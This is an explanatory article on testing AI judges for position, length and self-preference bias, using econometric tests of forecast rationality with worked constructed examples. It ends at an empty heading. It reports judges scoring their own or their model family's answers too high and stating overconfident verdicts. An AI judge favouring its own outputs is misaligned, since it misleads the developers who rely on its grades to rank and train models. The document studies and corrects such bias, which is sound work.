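# Testing and Correcting Bias in AI Judges with the Econometrics of Forecast Rationality

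## AI judges and the idea of treating a verdict as a forecast

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models in place of a person. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions on what counts as good, and it returns a verdict. Since the 1960s, economists have had tests for systematic errors in forecasts, such as forecasts of inflation. The same tests apply to an AI judge if we treat its score as a forecast of the verdict a careful human would give.

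### What judges do and why they replaced people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formats still in use. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. With a typical grading prompt, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes some reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. A judge can also state a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that a human reader would prefer the first answer.

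*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes comparisons as central to collecting preference data, the records of better and worse answers that developers use to train models, and ratings as important where someone needs an absolute number, as in marking students' work. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs). Ratings can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

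Human grading is slow and expensive, and most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. Older automatic measures, which compared an answer's wording with a reference text, worked badly on such questions. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. AI judges also made it possible to grade answers on a large scale. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges within five weeks. Their judges cost between 15 cents and 5 dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of input.

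*BabelJudge* (2026) lists the main uses of AI judges' scores: benchmarks, preference data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and quality checks on deployed products. An error in a judge can therefore misrank models and, through the preference data, affect the next model.

### Three biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. GPT-4 preferred an answer from GPT-3.5 when that answer came first, but switched to the rival answer when Zheng and colleagues swapped the two. A judge has length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, when it rewards length more than humans do. When the same researchers padded 23 answers by restating a list that each already contained, the early Anthropic model Claude-v1 called the padded version better in 91 per cent of cases. A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own or its model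 family's answers higher than their quality warrants. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25 per cent higher than human graders did.

Zheng and colleagues did not treat the last figure as proof because they had little data. A deeper problem, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, is that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

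That difficulty is a reason to define each bias relative to human verdicts. People also prefer some long answers to short ones, so a judge is biased toward length only if it rewards length more than they do.

### Label, score, error and information

Y is the human label, the verdict that the judge's score f is meant to predict. The judge error is Y − f, so a negative error means that the judge scored too high. The information set I is everything observable when the judge scored the item: the text of the question and answers, their length, their order and their author.

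Unlike the inflation figure an economist forecasts, a human label may already exist when the judge gives its score. The tests still apply as long as the judge could not see the label. They also don't require knowing how the forecaster reached the number. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, assume only that the tester observes some of the variables the forecaster had. This suits language models, because a tester can easily count the words in an answer but cannot list everything inside the model that affected the score.

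Authorship may or may not be in the judge's information set, because the prompt often omits the author's name but the style may reveal it. If authorship predicts a judge's errors, the judge may have misused that information or never had it. The evaluator knows the author and can use that knowledge to improve the scores in either case.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) defined the basic terms in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. A forecast is unbiased if its error averages zero, and efficient if its error is uncorrelated with the forecast itself. They tested efficiency by regressing outcomes on forecasts, and noted that "rational forecasting", as the economist John Muth defined it, also requires using all available information. This wider requirement is the useful one for AI judges, so efficiency here means that nothing observable at scoring time predicts the judge's error.

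A judge can be unbiased on average and still fail a test of efficiency. In a constructed example, humans approve 60 per cent of long answers and 60 per cent of short ones, while the judge states a probability of 0.8 for every long answer and 0.4 for every short one. The error (outcome minus forecast) averages −0.2 on long answers and +0.2 on short ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages zero overall. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) makes the same point about central-bank forecasts, where a test of the mean error can miss a systematic mistake because errors of opposite sign cancel.

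### The rationality condition

Suppose that a good score is one that minimises the expected squared error, given the information. Let m = E[Y | I], the average human label among items with exactly this information. The error then splits into two parts:

Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f)

Square both sides and take the average given I. Once the information is fixed, m − f is a constant, and Y − m averages zero by the definition of m, so the product of the two parts averages zero as well. What remains is

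E[(Y − f)² | I] = Var(Y | I) + (m − f)²

The first term is the variation in human labels that no judge could remove with this information. The second is smallest, at zero, when f = m. The best score is therefore the conditional average of the human label, and its error satisfies

E[Y − f | I] = 0

This is the rationality condition, which covers both unbiasedness and efficiency. It is testable because it implies that the judge error has zero average product with any feature computed from the information, such as word count or a marker for the answer shown first. A clear failure on one feature is enough to reject the condition, but a pass is weaker evidence because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, the result can depend on which variables the tester chose.

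Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, prove the result for forecasts in general. It assumes squared-error loss but almost nothing about how the data arise. Under other penalties the best forecast can be biased on purpose, so one has to know what a judge was supposed to minimise before calling it irrational. For example, a developer who would much rather block a harmless answer than release a dangerous one may want a safety judge that scores low, and a positive average error would then reflect the developer's priorities.

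### Which verdicts are already forecasts

The analogy is exact when the judge states the probability that a human prefers the first of two answers. Let Y be 1 if the human prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The conditional average of Y is then the probability of that preference, in the same unit as the judge's number. Among many pairs to which a rational judge gives 0.7, humans choose the first answer about 70 per cent of the time.

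A bare choice needs more care, because it gives the likelier label but not its probability. In a hypothetical case, humans prefer the first answer in 70 per cent of pairs of some kind, and the judge always picks the first answer. If a verdict for the first answer is coded as 1, the judge's average error is −0.3, although no other fixed choice would be right more often. Economists face the same problem with surveys, such as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York question about future earnings. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 answers to it and could reject rationality if the answers were means or medians, but not if respondents had reported the single most likely value.

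For pass/fail verdicts, two error rates supply the conversion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of truly good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly bad answers it fails. "Truly" means according to the human label, which has troubles of its own. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's expected pass rate is

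θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The arithmetic for three models of different quality runs as follows:

| True pass rate | Judge's expected pass rate | Average judge error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.06 |

The judge overrates the weakest model and underrates the strongest, so a true gap of 40 points between them shrinks to 24. In the middle row, the average is right only because two kinds of mistake cancel, and the judge still misjudges 15 per cent of the individual answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same formula applies to win rates in pairwise comparisons.

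One can also turn each verdict into a probability. For the model in the first row, humans approve 75 per cent of the answers that the judge passes and 12.5 per cent of those it fails, so "pass" becomes 0.75 and "fail" becomes 0.125. These values depend on the model's true pass rate, so a model with a different rate would need different values.

Ratings are the hardest verdicts to treat as forecasts. A 7 out of 10 has no natural unit in common with a human's yes or no, and dividing it by ten does not make it a probability. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) observes that researchers rarely vary the design of the numerical scale as a separate factor. There is therefore little evidence on what a given number of points means.

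One remedy is to have humans use the judge's own scale. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that three human evaluators graded 60 examples with the judge's rubric on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge was on average 0.26 points more generous, so the average error (human score minus judge score) was −0.26. The correlation between judge and human scores was only 0.34, so the small average error is little guide to how well the judge ranked individual answers.

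The other remedy is to take a sample of items that have both a human label and a judge score, and replace each rating with the average human label of the items that received it. If humans approved 62 per cent of the answers rated 7, then 7 becomes 0.62. Within that sample, the converted scores are unbiased at every rating by construction, so testing them for unbiasedness requires fresh labels. The original sample can still be used to test whether length, position or authorship predicts the remaining error.

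### Why more judging does not remove bias

A judge's error consists of noise, which varies from item to item and averages out, and bias, which remains after averaging. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error of a forecast into the square of its average error and the variance around that average. Taking the mean over n independently drawn items divides the variance by n but leaves the squared bias unchanged.

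The judge in the first row of the table has an expected pass rate of 0.60, while the true rate is 0.50. With 100 judged answers, a conventional 95 per cent interval around the expected pass rate runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. With 10,000 answers it runs from 0.59 to 0.61, so the larger study gives a more precise estimate but its interval excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues point out that, for their corrected estimates, unlimited judging removes the uncertainty from the test items but not the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample.

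Running the judge again on the same items does not help either. Norman and colleagues measured how well each judge reproduced its own verdicts across runs. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect repetition, so there was hardly any run-to-run noise to average out. Yet it had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, choosing the answer in the first slot at a rate 19 percentage points away from an even split.

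### Rationality tests on language models so far

Economists already run tests of this kind on language models that forecast numbers rather than give verdicts. Bini, Cong and colleagues (*Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2025; latest draft January 2026) showed models 40 past values of a random series and asked for the next ones. Each value equalled a fixed fraction of the previous value plus a random shock. They then estimated the fraction that each model's forecasts implied and compared it with the true one. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came close when they forecast one step ahead. Smaller models treated the series as more persistent than it was, as human subjects also do, and so did the large models when they forecast five steps ahead. All of these models are now several generations old.

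In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) regressed a newer model's forecast errors on its forecast revisions. Upward revisions predicted forecasts that were too high, a sign of overreaction. After they trained the model further on rational forecasts, the relation was no longer statistically significant.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying judging. A rational reasoner cannot predict which way its own opinion will move, because if it could, it would already have changed its opinion. The paper therefore regresses the change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief. In one task, models decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given the abstract and reviews, which is essentially a judging task. Starting beliefs predicted the changes across the models and subjects tested. However, the test does not use human labels,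 so it cannot measure the judge error itself.

No published study appears to have run the full set of forecast tests on AI judges, and the translation above is derived from two mostly separate literatures. Researchers who validate judges usually assess agreement, correlation and consistency. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, then compares judges with humans on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Norman and colleagues found that 85 per cent raw agreement on a widely used benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. But a correlation stays the same if a judge adds one point to every score, and kappa does not measure whether disagreements depend on the answer's length or the order of the pair.

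## Testing whether judge scores are unbiased

A judge can rank answers well and still give scores that are too high, too low or too far apart. Economists test forecasts for these faults in two ways. The weaker test checks only the average error, and the stronger one compares outcomes with forecasts at every forecast level.

The earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will serve as a constructed example for both. When half of the answers are good, its verdicts on 100 of them are:

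| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Bad answers | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge's score f is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The human label Y is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. In practice, the two rates come from a labelled sample.

### The mean-error test

As before, this judge's mean error is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. To test whether such a figure could be chance, write the error as a constant plus noise,

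Y − f = δ + ν

and test δ = 0. The estimate of δ is the average error in the labelled sample. If it lies more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero, the test rejects unbiasedness at the 5 per cent level. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that the usual regression test demands more than unbiasedness, whereas δ = 0 is exactly equivalent to it.

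In the constructed example, the error is −1 for 15 answers in 100, +1 for 5 and zero for the other 80. Its mean is −0.10 and its mean square is 0.20, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 and its standard deviation is 0.436. With 150 independent answers, the standard error of the mean would be 0.436/√150 = 0.036, so the mean error would be 2.8 standard errors below zero.

But answers in a labelled sample are often not independent. If five of them respond to the same prompt and the judge misunderstands that prompt, it may misgrade all five. A standard error clustered by prompt allows for this. Let e be an answer's error and ē the average error over all n answers. Add up e − ē within each prompt, square each prompt's sum, and add the squares:

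standard error = (1/n) √ Σ over prompts (Σ within prompt (e − ē))²

Errors that share a sign within a prompt make these sums larger. With k answers per prompt and a correlation r between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)r. If the 150 answers come from 30 prompts with five answers each and r is 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The standard error then rises to 0.053 and the mean error is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the test no longer rejects.

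A bootstrap does the same by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, resampled whole tasks 1,000 times. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, resampled both judges and types of task, because their main set of 448 comparisons came from only eight judges and eight types of task.

AI judges often fail the mean-error test, and by wide margins. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 configurations of AI judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9. The interval for the mean error excluded zero in all 33 cases. The judge was harsher than the workers in 29 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers 3.23 points lower than the workers did on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar spread for 977 essays from ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving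 exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. On another set of essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1 per cent of the score range, while the spread among the AI judges was 15 to 33 per cent.

A small mean error is evidence of low bias only in the quantity that was averaged. In Lyu and Thompson's study, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest mean error of any judge, scoring answers 0.12 points too high on average. But it gave 78.4 per cent of the answers a 7 or more, the level at which work is usable without edits, while workers gave only 61.1 per cent of them a 7 or more. To test for bias in the share of acceptable answers, researchers should therefore first convert both sets of ratings to 1 for a 7 or more and 0 otherwise. A zero mean error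 also doesn't show that a judge can tell answers apart, because a program that gave every answer the average human rating would pass the test.

### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

The score is part of what the judge knows, so the rationality condition implies E[Y | f] = f at every score. Mincer and Zarnowitz pictured this requirement as a scatter diagram of forecasts and outcomes with a 45-degree "line of perfect forecasts". A forecast is unbiased if the point formed by the two averages lies on that line. They wanted the whole regression line to lie on it, and so they estimated

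Y = α + βf + u

and tested α = 0 and β = 1 jointly. If the joint test rejected, they tested separately for a zero mean error and for a slope of 1. A judge's labelled sample calls for clustering by prompt here too.

Least squares gives β = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and α is the average label minus β times the average score. Subtracting f from both sides of the regression shows what the slope measures:

Y − f = α + (β − 1)f + u

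The slope is 1 exactly when the judge error is uncorrelated with the score.

The constructed judge's score takes only two values, so the fitted line passes through the average label at each. As calculated earlier, these averages are 5/40 = 0.125 for a fail and 45/60 = 0.75 for a pass, so the intercept is 0.125 and the slope is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The covariance formula gives the same slope. Y and f are both 1 for 45 per cent of answers, so their covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The variance of f is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 0.15/0.24 = 0.625.

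This judge fails the joint test, but so would any imperfect judge that gives only pass/fail verdicts, because an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would require every passed answer to be good and every failed one bad. For such judges, the regression is more useful for estimating how often passed and failed answers are good. It is a fair test of rationality when the judge states probabilities or uses the same scale as the human graders.

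### Scores that are too extreme or too compressed

A slope β below 1 means that the judge's scores are too extreme. If β is 0.5, two answers that the judge scores four points apart differ by only two points, on average, in the human ratings. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too compressed, so the human ratings differ by more, on average, than the judge's scores do. A slope of zero means that the scores have no linear relationship with the human ratings.

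Two small comparisons suggest that judges' scores are too extreme. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) plots average human ratings of how biased a chatbot's answers were against a judge's ratings. The human averages are higher than the judge's ratings at the low end and slightly lower at the high end, so they span a narrower range. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ordered versions of computer code much as a human rater did, but its gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. If the human's scores were plotted against the judge's, a line through the two group averages would have a slope of about 1/2.8 = 0.36. That comparison rests on one rater and 20 pairs, and the paper does not treat the human's scores as necessarily correct.

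The coefficients are easy to misread. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits this regression for each judge and grading rubric, without using the name. With the human score on the left-hand side, a slope far below 1 means the judge's scores are too spread out, but the paper describes it as compression toward the middle. The paper also takes a positive intercept as a sign that the judge under-rates, but the intercept is the expected label at a score of zero, not the average error. The constructed judge has an intercept of +0.125 and over-rates by 0.10.

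Such confusion often comes from running the regression in the other direction. Mincer and Zarnowitz put the forecast on the right-hand side because it is available before the outcome. If one regresses the judge score on the human label, the slope is below 1 even for a rational judge. A rational judge's scores satisfy Cov(Y, f) = Var(f), so the reverse slope is Var(f)/Var(Y), the share of the variation in labels that the scores explain. For the constructed judge, the reverse slope is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the difference between its pass rates on good and bad answers. This difference is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

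*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports reverse slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 for judges grading essays, and 0.50 when it regresses one human rater on another. These figures alone cannot show that the judges' scores are too compressed. The same is true of the results in *LLM Judges as Raters*, which groups the ENEM essays by quality and finds that judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. If human scores define the groups, any imperfect predictor will tend to score the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low, which is why the informative test groups essays by judge score.

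A rational judge's scores should also vary less than the human labels, since Var(Y) = Var(f) + Var(u). Mincer and Zarnowitz noted that efficient economic forecasts of change likewise vary less than actual changes, and they did not count this as a defect. By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B's scores are too spread out, although Lyu and Thompson call them compressed because their standard deviation is 0.83 times that of the workers' ratings. Even after recalibration, none of the judges with nearly complete data explained more than 8.5 per cent of the variance in those ratings. A rational score that explained 8.5 per cent would have a standard deviation only √0.085 = 0.29 times the workers'. These figures imply a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of at most about 0.29/0.83 = 0.35 for GPT-OSS-120B.

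### Passing one test and failing the other

Averaging both sides of the regression gives the link between the two tests:

mean error = α − (1 − β) × average score

For the constructed judge, the mean error is 0.125 − 0.375 × 0.6 = −0.10, as before. The mean error is zero whenever α = (1 − β) × average score, and an intercept of 0 with a slope of 1 is only one way to satisfy this equation. This is why Holden and Peel call the regression condition sufficient but not necessary for unbiasedness.

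The constructed judge had a mean error of zero on the model with 75 per cent good answers. But 30 per cent of the answers the judge failed from that model were good, as were 90 per cent of those it passed, so the intercept is 0.3 and the slope is 0.6.

Central-bank forecasts can also pass a test of their mean error and fail the joint test. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, the 26 forecasts made four quarters ahead had a mean error of only 0.13 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.76. But the regression line had an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42, and the joint test clearly rejected unbiasedness. According to the line, inflation averaged 2.4 per cent after a forecast of 2 per cent and only 2.8 per cent after a forecast of 3 per cent.

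The mean-error test is still worth running separately. The joint test spreads its power over two coefficients, so in a small sample it can miss a bias that the mean-error test detects. For the same bank's forecasts of economic growth four quarters ahead, the mean-error test gave a p-value of 0.04 and the joint test gave 0.06.

### Splitting the squared error

The regression also divides a judge's mean squared error into parts with different remedies. Write the error as

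Y − f = mean error + (β − 1)(f − average score) + u

The three terms are uncorrelated, since the first is a constant and least squares makes u uncorrelated with f. Squaring and averaging gives Mincer and Zarnowitz's decomposition, in which ρ is the correlation between label and score:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − β)² Var(f) + (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)

They described the correction as two movements of the regression line. A parallel shift removes the mean part, and a rotation until the slope is 1 removes the slope part. Replacing f with α + βf does both at once. The third part is irreducible only in the sense that no linear correction can reduce it. A curved correction or additional information might still do so.

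The constructed judge is wrong on 20 answers in 100, so its mean squared error is 0.20:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.10² | 0.010 |
| Slope error | 0.375² × 0.24 | 0.034 |
| Remainder | (1 − 0.375) × 0.25 | 0.156 |

Here ρ² is 0.15²/(0.24 × 0.25), which happens to equal 0.375. The correction removes about 22 per cent of the squared error.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the method to business forecasts of the American economy for 1953 to 1963. Their main results cover nine series of 10 or 11 annual forecasts each. The joint test rejected in most cases, largely because forecasters had underestimated national product and consumption. All nine slopes were below 1, though eight were between 0.91 and 0.97. The remainder was usually the largest part of the error, and the slope part was usually the smallest.

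There were exceptions, which show when a correction helps. In one set of consumption forecasts, the mean part made up 76 per cent of the squared error and the slope part 12 per cent. These forecasts had nearly three times the squared error of a simple extrapolation from past values. Correcting them with the regression line cut their squared error from 100.7 to 11.8, about a third of the extrapolation's. The line was fitted to the same eleven years it corrected, so the gain on new forecasts would probably have been smaller. The same forecasters' industrial production forecasts had almost nothing to correct, because 95 per cent of the error was in the remainder.

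Recalibration can remove a large part of an AI judge's error and still leave a large part. For Claude Opus 4.7, the square of the mean error that Lyu and Thompson measured is 10.4, while the variance of the workers' ratings is 3.8. Recalibration brought the mean error of every judge with nearly complete data to within 0.003 points of zero. But the errors of the best recalibrated score still had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for the ratings themselves. Some of the remaining error may come from disagreement among workers, since each answer had only one rating.

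Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, regroup the parts as

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the sum of the mean and slope parts. Uncertainty is the variance of the labels, and discrimination is the amount of that variance the recalibrated score explains. For the constructed judge, the equation is 0.044 − 0.094 + 0.250 = 0.200.

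They contribute a test of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. In large samples the estimated parts are approximately normal, and estimating the regression line does not change their variance. That approximation fails when the true miscalibration or discrimination is zero, because the estimate cannot fall below zero. Their test is valid whether or not the true value is zero, which makes it somewhat conservative. When they applied it to American inflation surveys, professional forecasters discriminated significantly better than consumers, although the two groups' overall accuracy usually did not differ significantly.

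Dimitriadis and Puke also show that a better forecast can fail the Mincer–Zarnowitz test while a worse one passes. Of two models that forecast the variance of stock-index returns, the more accurate failed with a p-value of 0.001 and the less accurate passed with 0.991. The more accurate model had far more discrimination but was slightly miscalibrated. The same can happen when comparing two judges on the same labelled sample. The judge that discriminates better is then usually the better choice, because a regression can correct miscalibration but cannot add information. Dimitriadis and Puke's framework allows for cross-sectional data such as graded answers, but the variance estimate would have to account for any clustering among the answers.

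### Judges that state probabilities

When a judge states probabilities and the label is 0 or 1, the usual plot is a reliability diagram, which groups items by stated probability and plots each group's share of positive labels against its average stated probability. A rational judge's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Dimitriadis and Puke describe the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression as essentially a linear version of this diagram. They prefer the line to finer groupings and flexible curves because those tend to fit noise.

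The straight line remains a valid basis for the test with binary labels, since under rationality the average label at each f is f itself. As a correction it has the drawback that it can produce values below 0 or above 1. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, avoids this by working with log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1 | f) = a + b × logit(f)

A rational judge has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme. For example, if a = 0 and b = 0.5, a stated probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) is corrected to 0.75 (odds of √9 = 3 to 1). Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is fixed at 0. Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so Afrin and Shihab moved them inward by one millionth.

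Some judges instead state their confidence in their own verdict. A judge that picks the second answer with 80 per cent confidence gives the first a probability of 0.2. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that judges systematically express more confidence than their accuracy supports. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines this overconfidence in 14 models, using reliability diagrams and five numerical measures. Overconfidence corresponds to a slope below 1, although randomly flipped human labels would also lower the slope.

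The Brier score is the mean squared error of a stated probability. Afrin and Shihab's eight main judges averaged 0.414 before any correction, considerably worse than the 0.25 they would get by always stating 0.5. These judges were small open models, and the labels came from automatic rules such as matching a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about frontier judges.

Another common measure, the calibration error, is the average distance between the stated probabilities and the true shares, |E[Y | f] − f|. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is never smaller than the absolute mean error, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the mean but not in the distance. Reading the constructed judge's verdicts as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.20, twice its absolute mean error. They also show that recalibration with a strictly increasing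 curve leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A benchmark that scores judges only on ranking therefore gives the same result before and after the correction.

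## Testing whether judge errors can be predicted from length, position or authorship

A judge's scores can match human approval at every score level even if the judge overrates long answers, as long as it underrates short answers with the same scores. The tests so far use only the score, so they can't detect this bias. The efficiency test adds whatever else an evaluator could observe when the judge scored the answer, such as its length, position and author.

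### The error regression

Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, regressed the errors of economists' growth predictions on a constant, the prediction itself and other information that the economists had. A version for AI judges is

Y − f = a + b f + c₁ longer + c₂ first + c₃ own + c₄ (own × longer) + u

Here "longer" is 1 if the answer is longer than the typical answer to that question, "first" is 1 if the judge saw it first, and "own" is 1 if the judge's own model wrote it. Each is 0 otherwise. The product term lets length bias differ between the judge's own answers and other models' answers.

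Position matters only in comparisons, where f is the probability that a human prefers a given answer in the pair. If that answer is always the one shown first, "first" equals 1 in every row and the intercept absorbs the position bias. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) avoids this by arranging each pair by a rule unrelated to the verdicts, such as the alphabetical order of the models' names.

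For a rational judge, every coefficient is zero. Setting only the c coefficients to zero gives back the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression in error form, with b equal to its slope minus 1. To test several coefficients at once, collect the estimates in a vector ĉ with estimated covariance matrix V̂ and compute

W = ĉ′ V̂⁻¹ ĉ

In large samples, W follows a chi-squared distribution under rationality, with one degree of freedom per coefficient. As with the mean error, V̂ should allow for clustering by prompt.

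### Separating length from authorship

In a constructed example, a judge's own model wrote half of the answers in a labelled sample. The coefficient on "longer" is −0.10, the coefficient on "own" is −0.06 and all the others are zero. The judge's own answers are longer in 75 per cent of cases and other models' answers in 25 per cent. The average errors are then:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers | All answers |
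|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.135 |
| Other models' | 0 | −0.10 | −0.025 |

The raw gap between own and other answers is −0.11, which is the authorship coefficient plus the effect of the difference in length:

−0.06 + (0.75 − 0.25) × (−0.10) = −0.11

So nearly half of the apparent self-preference is length bias. Authorship also distorts the estimate of length bias. Comparing all longer answers with all shorter ones gives a gap of −0.13, because three quarters of the longer answers are the judge's own.

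The interaction is zero here because length adds the same error in both rows. If the error on the judge's own longer answers were −0.20, the interaction would be −0.04. The judge would then have a length bias of 0.14 on its own answers and 0.10 on other models' answers.

With 400 independent answers and a residual standard deviation of 0.436, each of the two coefficients has a standard error of 0.050. The length coefficient is 2.0 standard errors from zero and the authorship coefficient only 1.2, but W for the pair is 10.3, above the 5 per cent critical value of 5.99. Because length and authorship are correlated, it takes more data to estimate how much of the bias comes from each than to show that the judge is biased.

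### Why the error goes on the left

The test regresses the judge's error on length, rather than its score, because humans also respond to length. Suppose humans approve 60 per cent of longer answers and 50 per cent of shorter ones, while the judge's average scores are 0.70 and 0.50. Regressing the score on an indicator for longer answers gives a coefficient of +0.20, half of which matches human taste. Regressing the error gives 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which is the human response to length minus the judge's.

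*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, pools human and judge grades and models how each type of grader responds to a feature. If the model is linear and both types grade the same answers, the difference between their responses to the feature equals the feature's coefficient in the error regression without the score. The method also handles ordered ratings and multiple graders of each type. The paper illustrates it on simulated data, so it contains no evidence about real judges.

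Including the score on the right changes what the coefficient means. Suppose that humans rate longer answers one point higher, and that the judge does exactly the same but adds random noise. Let the noise have the same variance as human ratings have among answers of equal length. Without the score, the length coefficient is zero. With the score, the regression becomes, apart from a constant,

Y − f = −0.5 f + 0.5 × longer

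Even if the judge rewards length just as humans do, a short answer with a high score probably owes more of that score to noise than a long answer with the same score does. An evaluator could therefore use length to improve the scores. Both versions of the test are worth running. The version without the score compares how the judge and humans respond to a feature such as length, while the version that includes the score measures whether the feature would improve it.

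Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, reverse the regression, explaining the judge's score with the human score and indicators for answers from the judge itself and from its model family. The coefficient on the judge's own answers measures how much higher the judge scores its own answer than another model's answer that humans rated equally.

A rational judge, whose errors are unpredictable, may still show self-preference in the *Play Favorites* regression if its own answers really are better. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an analogous example with weather forecasts. A forecaster states a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and 0.2 in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The errors average zero in each city. But the forecast for A is 0.6 higher than the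 forecast for B on both rainy and dry days, so a regression of forecasts on outcomes and city would show a "bias" of 0.6 towards A.

The error regression can also give misleading results when verdicts are pass/fail. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 treats equally good answers alike, but its average error is −0.10 for a model with 50 per cent good answers and +0.06 for one with 90 per cent. If the stronger model were the judge's own, the own-answer coefficient would be +0.16 even though the judge treated both models' answers the same way.

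### Association and cause

A non-zero coefficient means that the feature predicts a gap between human and judge verdicts, not that it caused the judge's verdict. Longer answers may contain more examples or more errors, and the judge may be responding to those rather than to length. Establishing cause requires changing the feature while holding the rest fixed, for example by padding an answer or swapping the order of a pair. The coefficient can also be zero when the judge does respond to the feature, if it responds exactly as humans do.

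An association between authorship and judge error can be hard to explain. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than humans did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, that answer had a feature described as fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing. Wedgwood et al. consider this a likely partial explanation, but they also report that GPT-5.1 rewarded this feature about six points less than humans did, which should have counted against those answers. An error regression that included both authorship and this feature would show more clearly whether the feature helps explain the preference.

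### Bridge

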